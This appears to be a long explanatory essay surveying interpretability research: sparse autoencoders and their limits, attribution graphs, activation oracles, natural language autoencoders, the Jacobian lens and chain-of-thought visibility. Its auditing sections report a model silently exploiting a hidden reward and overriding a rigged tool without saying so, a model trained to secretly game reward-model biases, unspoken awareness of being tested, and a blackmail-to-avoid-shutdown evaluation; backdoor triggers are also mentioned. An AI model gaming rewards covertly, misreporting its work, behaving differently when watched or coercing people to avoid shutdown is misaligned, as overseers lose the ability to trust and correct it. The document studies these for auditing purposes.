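Larger dictionaries also organize features differently from smaller ones. Anthropic had already seen a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues found that features also merge. For example, a small dictionary might have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a single feature for "blue square".

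The penalty encourages such mergers even if the network keeps the two properties separate. In the example with the cat and the car, the autoencoder could rebuild (0, 1) perfectly by setting both features to 1, with a penalty of 0.2. A fourth feature with the direction (0, 1) would do the same with a penalty of only 0.1. If cats and cars appear together often enough, a larger dictionary will include a "cat and car" feature, even though the network has only three features.

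To see how common mergers are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It represented each direction as a mixture of about four directions from a much smaller dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a feature for rugby included sport, Ireland and words that start with R. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the matching feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

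These mixtures accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. They also don't show that the network itself represents Einstein by combining these parts. But the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, clearly affects what counts as a single feature. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

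### The same data, a different start

Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of the same size, changing only the random starting values. They matched the features of two dictionaries to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs, and counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder weights had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42 per cent of them in a small model, Pythia 160M, and two of 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

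Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. A single autoencoder will therefore miss some easily interpreted features.

The earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had instead reported that training was robust to the choice between two random starts. Paulo and Belrose attribute the high overlap in earlier work to smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalizes the size of activations. They also found that this design was more stable.

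The most detailed reply is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The features were more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose's, but the autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule was looser, since it compared only the directions used to reconstruct the layer's activations.

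Removing stable features also damaged the copies of the activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones did. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for the fact that these are active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic labels, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

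Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the space of activations, even though their individual directions differed. This suggests that even the unstable features are not arbitrary. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same flat field using different pairs of directions, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

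Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial activations to check that this could happen. Eighty of the true features had independent directions, and another twenty lay in one plane. The independent features reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this does not explain every unstable feature in a real model. They also found that stable features from several runs could be combined into one dictionary without making its reconstructions of the activations worse.

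A feature that is stable across autoencoders may still not belong to the network. All 96 autoencoders had the same size, limit on active features and data. If that limit favours a "blue square" feature, it might do so in every autoencoder.

### Concepts that need a circle

A single concept may occupy a region that spans several directions, so that no one direction can express it. Days of the week are an example. Monday follows Sunday, but a straight line from Monday to Sunday puts them at opposite ends. Placing every day next to its neighbours takes a circle, which needs two dimensions.

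*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines when a concept needs more than one dimension. The definition excludes anything that splits into independent parts, as a location splits into latitude and longitude, and sets of alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds. The circle of weekdays passes both tests, because its horizontal and vertical positions depend on each other however the circle is rotated.

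A sparse autoencoder tends to split such a circle into separate features. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is a seventh of a turn away, at (0.62, 0.78). Rebuilding Tuesday from one direction that points right and one that points up takes activations that add up to 1.40. With a separate direction for Tuesday, it takes an activation of only 1. The penalty grows with the total activation, so it favours a feature for each day. The labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" would be correct, but a list of them would not show that the network places the days in a circle.

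Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping features with similar directions and examining the activations each group reconstructed. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. They also changed positions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and report that the models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

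*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" The model arranges the months in a circle at the word "August", but it then treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than moving around the circle. It appears to use the same machinery as for ordinary addition, with circles that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12.

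To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's activation from the question about August into an unrelated sum. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted number or that number plus 100 in over 60 per cent of cases. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer "February". The researchers could not reliably find the circle of months at the end of the question until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two numbers by layer 18.

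The circle in Engels and colleagues' experiments may therefore supply the input to a calculation that happens elsewhere. A researcher who found only the circle would correctly describe how the model represents months but could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how it adds them. Neurons were useful units in this case. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 of them, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, and found that the 28 fell into groups with different periods.

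Circular representations encode familiar concepts in an unfamiliar form. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the shape of a representation does not determine whether people can understand it. A complicated surface could represent the time of day, and a single direction could represent something nobody can name.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Autoencoders never reproduce a network's activations perfectly. Researchers usually report the share of the variation that an autoencoder reproduces, which is about 89 per cent in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment. No feature captures the other 11 per cent, so no label describes it. Using more compute to train larger dictionaries may not eliminate this error, because earlier research at OpenAI found that it seemed to level off above zero as dictionaries grew.

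Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. They first tried to predict the error by multiplying the original activation by a fixed table of weights. This would work if, for example, the dictionary had no feature for some direction, since the error would then contain the activation's component along that direction. Depending on the autoencoder, this method predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error. Larger dictionaries also mostly had large errors on the same words in the same texts as smaller ones.

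The predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, which suggests that this part contains features the autoencoder had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant regardless of dictionary size, as long as the number of active features was the same. Autoencoders trained on this remainder copied it less well and found features that were harder to interpret. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced activations with the autoencoder's copies, both parts of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

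The stubborn remainder has more ordinary explanations than concepts that people could not understand. Some of it comes from the autoencoder's reading step, which does not always choose the best features even when the dictionary contains them. Choosing the features more carefully reduced the remainder only slightly. Using the output of autoencoders from earlier parts of the network reduced it more, so some of the remainder is related to things that researchers have already decomposed elsewhere. The remainder may also contain concepts with shapes that a sum of a few directions approximates poorly. These explanations do not rule out concepts that people could not understand.

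Sparse autoencoders probably also miss rare concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four leading autoencoder designs all reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The TopK design recovered 43 per cent. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. Anyone looking for an unusual concept, or one that a model uses only in rare and dangerous situations, would need to be especially careful.

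### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A method that finds the network's own concepts should find very little in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones that had the same average and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models, and had a language model label the features. The same language model then scored each label by reading passages with certain words marked and judging whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

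Labels for the random networks often scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially with larger models. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random input, the scores fell almost to chance.

Most features in the random networks responded to only one word or a few, whereas features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues argue that a high label score does not show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned. Because the features differed, they do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from training.

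A better test, from Gerasimov and colleagues, is whether a feature reappears across runs. When they repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that reappeared fell sharply, although the labels could still score well. A researcher can use both tests and discard a feature that has a convincing label but appears in only one run.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made the autoencoder partly random instead. In one version, they chose every direction in the dictionary at random, kept those directions fixed, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. They compared these versions with normal autoencoders on standard tests, including labelling features, finding a feature for a topic such as sentiment, and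 changing one fact about a city without changing others.

| Test | Normal | Directions kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a topic | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because directions kept near a random start are not entirely random. With a similarity of 0.8, training can still determine 36 per cent of a direction's squared length, which may be enough to capture something real. Completely fixed directions did noticeably worse on two of the tests, reproducing only 58 per cent of the variation and scoring between 0.57 and 0.62 for changing facts. They could still match normal autoencoders at finding a topic, probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that fit any common topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues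 describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should have to clearly beat the partly random ones.

### Features that track a concept but do nothing

A feature can also be stable and well labelled but play no part in the computation. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Krueger and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages whose rules they had written, so they knew which concepts a model would need. In one language, made up of arithmetic expressions, a model had to track how many more expressions it needed to complete a sequence. An autoencoder found a feature that was active exactly when one more was needed.

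If the model used this feature to count, forcing it on should make the model stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues set the feature to its maximum, to zero and to the negative of its maximum. In the cases they show, the model still produced the right number of expressions, whether that was one, two, four or eight. In a simple version of English, changing a feature for adjectives likewise had almost no effect on which kinds of words the model wrote. If a representation is a pattern that the network uses, these features are not representations, even though their labels are accurate.

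Menon and colleagues then changed the autoencoder's training to favour features that affect the model's output. They mixed the features of two similar words in some proportion and penalised the autoencoder if the model's output was not mixed in the same proportion. The new feature for adjectives changed the model's word choice in the expected direction, although large changes to the feature also made the model's sentences less grammatical. But the method worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, where the kind of word that can come next is always the same. It found nothing useful in the languages of brackets and arithmetic, where the next symbol depends on what came much earlier. The added penalty also biases the autoencoder towards features with simple effects.

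These models were tiny, and some features in large models, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, have strong effects. Researchers therefore have to test each feature they want to rely on. They also need a good baseline, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random features were as effective as normal features at changing facts about cities.

### Practical tasks

Even imperfect features could help with practical problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse features, and in 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, the team reported disappointing results from using sparse features to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A probe that used a few of these features learned the training examples, but on new kinds of requests it did worse than an ordinary probe that used the activations directly.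 The team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but did not abandon it. Later that year, it announced a broader move towards "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers start from a practical problem and try the simplest methods first.

This comparison favours probes in one respect, because researchers already had a concept of harmful intent and could collect labelled examples of it, which is all a probe needs. Nobody can collect labelled examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so there would be no probe to compare with. The results show that sparse autoencoders are a poor way to detect familiar concepts, but they are little evidence of whether autoencoders can reveal unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar concept would still have to be common enough to get a feature, and that feature would have to reappear in other runs and affect the model's output.

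### Attribution graphs

Anthropic used sparse features to trace whole computations. In March 2025 it published attribution graphs, on which it based its accounts of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of part of a layer from its input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation.

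For a given prompt, researchers draw each active feature as a point and connect it to the later features it influences. They hold the attention patterns fixed, which determine how much each word affects the others. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier points, so researchers can measure each one. They remove the weakest points, group similar features by hand and check the result by changing features in the original model.

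The transcoder's predictions have errors too, and Anthropic includes these in the graph as separate points. With them included, the contributions add up to exactly what the original model computes. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 from the features for Texas, 1 from those for capitals and 2 from an error. The graph then shows that a third of the feature's input is unexplained. But an error has no label and no connections leading into it, so the graph cannot trace what caused it. Since the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also cannot show why the model drew on the word "Dallas".

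Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even these successes covered only a small part of what the model computed. A graph's failure does not show that the model used an alien concept, because the missing step may be in an error term, in the attention patterns or spread across more features than a person can follow.

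Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits have no errors of this kind, because the neurons' activations fully determine the output of that part of the layer. But many of those neurons are hard to label, as with the question about Dallas. Sparse features are easier to label but leave part of the computation unexplained.

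## Can a network's inner states be put into words?

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a list of features, but someone still has to label the features and work out how they fit together. Researchers have therefore trained language models to read an activation and describe it in ordinary sentences. A sentence can express relationships that a list of labels can't, such as "the user writes in English but is probably Russian". But a language model's description can be convincing without being true, so researchers need to check it.

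### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know the answers to some questions. Pan and colleagues took them from conversations that began with a known instruction, such as a request for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation and a question, such as how the assistant engages the user, and learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction.

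Oracles can sometimes generalize beyond their training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) cites experiments by Karvonen and colleagues in which oracles recovered facts that a model had learned in additional training and that did not appear in the text the model was reading. In a common test, a model has learned to play a guessing game around a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle has to find the word from the model's activations.

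The oracles' answers are not very reliable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent in either direction. Asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worked on oracles that read several layers at once, and began to explore whether repeated sampling could show how certain an oracle is.

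Better oracles would still have the same bias as probes, because someone has to think of the right question. An oracle can also produce a sensible answer from the question alone, for example when researchers ask whether a model represents the user as Russian.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to produce descriptions without needing questions or known answers. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from this description alone. If the activation came from a text about Korean history, a description that mentions Korean history should help the reconstructor more than one that mentions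 cooking.

Training makes the average squared distance between the activation h and its copy h′ as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − h′‖².

Researchers usually report the share of the variation that the copies reproduce, where m is the average activation:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − m‖²).

Suppose always guessing the average, m, gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and the autoencoder's error is 0.15. The share of variance explained is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. This share would be 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing m.

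The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error, with rewards for descriptions that lead to close copies. The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the copies improved.

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 many pieces of text and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After this stage, the share explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. During that training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style.

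### Do the descriptions contain real information?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict something the activation should contain. For example, a model can often infer a user's occupation from a conversation, so a good description should sometimes mention it. The descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions contain information, but not that an autoencoder is the best way to get it.

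Editing a description can also change what the model does. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

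In a second experiment, a hidden instruction contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions made the model more likely to give an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions captured the model's belief about the reward.

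Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker interpretation. The edited description may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised, and the model may simply respond to it. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation represents a belief, the wording of the instruction or a tendency to produce certain answers.

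### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for problems in Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such case, the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. They might never have thought to ask an oracle whether the model believed the user was Russian.

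In another problem, the correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculator to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the calculator's result. An attribution graph supported this explanation.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, one description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". For each conversation, they described activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the conversation if any description mentioned a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests.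 They counted more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

The rate rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards awareness of a test and fell when they pushed them away from it. Making the tests more realistic also tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that tracked artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formats would behave the same way. The evidence therefore shows that the model distinguishes tests from normal use in some way, but "the model believes it is being tested" is only one possible label for that distinction.

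The method can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response with several thousand. Describing every token would take a lot of compute, since each activation requires about 500 tokens of text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to behave badly. Its training data described a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and it had learned to exploit those biases secretly. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly preferred it. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably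 help. The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the study, an advantage that an auditor would normally have too.

The descriptions are less useful for predicting behaviour in ordinary conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three methods for reading activations could help predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's response. None did better than reading the conversation alone. When a change did affect the response, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the cause to the behaviour only 0.6 per cent of the time. They often mentioned both without explaining the connection.

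### Invented details

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. A description of a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty might name a king or a historical source that the text never mentions. For Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a text were right, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about finer details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens. When they deleted one claim at a time, removing a true claim worsened the copy more, on average, than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

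The researchers don't fully know why the verbalizer invents details. As a language model, it may infer things that the activation does not contain, much as someone who hears "Joseon dynasty" might guess the name of a king. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so they think it less likely that the rewards directly encourage invention. But true claims help the reconstructor more, so they might have expected the rate to fall. Their checks compare claims about the text with the text itself, so they can't be used on claims about what the model intends or believes.

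In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. A short period of this training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. But using the judge throughout training made them vague and full of qualifications, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

### Training on false summaries

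In August 2026, independent researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on the summaries used at the start. They trained several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what Claude wrote in the summaries. In one version, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence, but further training removed it within 100 steps, because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor recover the activation. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, and this theme almost disappeared too.

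For the most revealing version, they told Claude to write false summaries. A text about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, got a summary that traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The table compares the results with those of an autoencoder that started from normal summaries:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share explained after the summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
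| Share explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up making almost equally good copies, although one's descriptions contained about eleven times as many true claims as the other's. Even with normal summaries, training improved the copies but made the descriptions less accurate.

One likely reason is that the false summaries still quoted the last words of each text correctly. An autoencoder trained using only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, still reached a share of 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern. If every text about sewing gets a false story about Portuguese villages, the reconstructor can learn that "Portuguese villages" means sewing.

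These researchers used a small, fairly old model and much less training data than Anthropic's team used for the same model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produces far more true claims than either of theirs, even though its share explained is lower, at 0.61. This comparison is between different models, but it also suggests that the share explained is a poor measure of whether the claims are true.

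### What the reconstruction score shows

Even a perfect score would show only that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Suppose a network represents nothing about ship engines except whether they are cold. An autoencoder might describe every cold engine as "a poem about a harbour" and every warm one as "a recipe for soup". The reconstructor could still rebuild each activation perfectly from these false descriptions. Šekrst and Geld call this the difference between identifying a state and describing it. They worry that readers will overlook it, partly because Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for a general audience, presents the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

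Rewording the descriptions is one way to look for a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the reconstructor's copies became only slightly worse. The reconstructor therefore doesn't depend much on the exact wording. It could still depend on a false meaning, because a paraphrase would preserve it. If "a poem about a harbour" were false but useful to the reconstructor, "verses about a port" would work just as well.

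A better test uses a second reconstructor that has never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tried this with small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where it was possible to know exactly what each activation contained. In all five runs with standard training, the original reconstructor relied on false details. The second reconstructor mostly ignored these but still used the true ones, which suggests that the false details served as a code between the verbalizer and the original reconstructor.

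Dingeto found a different problem in a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder made good copies, but changing a specific claim in a description noticeably affected the copy for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. The test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time, so it misses many claims that matter. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would still be only about 7.5 per cent. The copies seem to depend mostly on the general topic, and many of the details appear to be missing from the activation, so the verbalizer must be guessing them.

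Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, attributes this to the training, in which the verbalizer never has to rule out a wrong description. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to pick which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. It picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, it picked the original 60.2 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 35 comparisons. The test assumed that the original descriptions were true. If the original claim was already false, neither description was right, so the result may somewhat understate the reconstructor's ability.

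Dingeto proposes training the model under study as well, so that simple probes can always read certain facts from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers reported these facts correctly and the codes disappeared. In a small real language model, the descriptions were correct about these facts less than half the time. The approach also works only for facts that researchers choose in advance.

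### Unsayable or only unsaid?

An autoencoder with a score of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained. Some of this could involve concepts that have no words. It could also have simpler causes, such as a description that is too short, a verbalizer that has not learned to mention something, or a reconstructor that has not learned to use it. For the Claude models, training typically reduced the unexplained share from 60–70 per cent to 20–40 per cent, so text could convey much of what was missing at first.

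Bazzani and Mossing give a clear example of information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. It usually guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations, written by an autoencoder, than from the original text. These are familiar concepts, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could often identify them from the text alone. Qwen3-8B's failure to report them therefore does not show that they cannot be put into words.

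Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description might leave something out:

- The activation may not contain it. Longer training and better designs did not help the autoencoder to report whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because activations reveal little about what the model would have done without the hint.
- Mentioning it may not help the reconstructor. Descriptions of how a model solved maths problems improved early in training and then got worse, even though the copies kept improving.
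- The verbalizer may need more training. Its ability to find a secret word kept improving for most of the training.

A model may also contain information that it can't express at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors, in which a hidden trigger makes a model behave differently. A model might be unable to describe its own trigger even though other methods can detect it. The trigger might be ordinary, such as a particular phrase, so even information that a model can't express may be easy for people to understand.

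The unexplained share also does not measure how much the missing information matters. Researchers tested three open autoencoders on several versions of one maths problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup. The autoencoders reconstructed the resulting activations less accurately than if they had output the average activation every time. A difference that determines the right answer may be only a tiny part of an activation, so an autoencoder can get a high score without capturing it reliably.

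### What a model is ready to say

An autoencoder's descriptions come from a verbalizer, which may use its own wording. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look instead for concepts the model itself is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for each token in the model's vocabulary.

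To find these directions, they calculate how a tiny change to an activation in layer ℓ would affect the final layer, both at the same token t and at every later token t′. They then average the results over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final layer at t′ / change in layer ℓ at t).

J is a large table of numbers that converts an activation into its usual effect on the final layer. The model's normal last step then turns this effect into a score for each token. Because J is averaged over many prompts, it shows what an activation tends to make the model output, even if the model does not output it for the current prompt.

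In an example on Neuronpedia, a website with interactive interpretability tools, a user asks the model Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing any reasoning, and the lens can reveal the unwritten step, "spider". Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange".

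Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can represent together. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations. For individual concepts, the typical share was 6 to 7 per cent, but this small part largely determined what the model could report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then tried to replace it with another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials when they changed only the part inside the J-space, and in 5 per cent when they changed only the part outside it with equal strength. That effect disappeared when they also prevented the new item from entering the J-space in later layers.

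The J-space matters much more for some tasks than for others. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its most active directions, Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on questions that required several unspoken steps dropped close to zero. Its accuracy on maths problems fell less when it could write out its reasoning.

It may still be possible to put the other 90 per cent into words. When the model had to continue a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model had used the same concept both times but was ready to report it only the second time. Many of the sparse features outside the J-space also concern grammar and other routine bookkeeping, which people can describe. Pierucci and colleagues see the J-space as a practical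 way to ask how much of a model's inner organisation is directly available for verbal report. That is a different question from how much of it people could describe.

The lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two tokens, and a reader has to realise that they belong together. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues cannot make sense of some lists. These might be noise, concepts without a single-word name, or something meaningful that nobody has recognised yet.

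### New words for people and models

Existing words can only approximate a concept that has no name, so Hewitt and colleagues want people and models to develop new words together. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English uses "blue" for both. English speakers can still learn the distinction, and the Russian words make it easier to talk about.

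*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a way to teach a model a new word. A language model stores each word or token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add an embedding for the new word and adjust only those numbers until the word has the desired effect, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one informal experiment, they trained a new word for the small open model Gemma-3-4B on examples that used the word to request a kind of answer and then gave a single-sentence answer. When the word was used in later prompts, the model answered a range of questions in single sentences.

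When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, but the word did lead the model to give shorter answers. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". They are a real example of the problem with the harbour and the soup, since an ordinary word can have a consistent effect on a model's behaviour but mean something else to a human reader. A model's own definition of a new word therefore needs testing, for example by checking whether it has the same effect as the word.

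The experiment started with a concept people already understood, so it shows that a model can learn a new word from people. To name one of the model's own concepts, researchers would first have to find it and collect examples, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's chess plans. A name would have made those plans easier to discuss, but the grandmasters would still have needed the examples to learn what it meant.

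## What do a model's visible thoughts leave out?

People can read a model's chain of thought without an autoencoder or a lens because the model writes it in ordinary words. It often looks like a careful person's rough work, and developers use it to check what their models are doing. But the record is incomplete, because a model can also reason in its activations without writing anything down. The newest models can do much more of this than earlier ones.

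### The Visible Thoughts Project

In 2021, when language models usually answered without showing any reasoning, MIRI started the Visible Thoughts Project on the hypothesis that training models to produce visible thoughts would make them easier to understand. MIRI planned to test this on text adventures, in which a player types an action and a language model, acting as the "dungeon master", describes what happens next. Models of the time were already good at writing English paragraphs, and a thoughtful author can often explain why a story should continue in a certain way.

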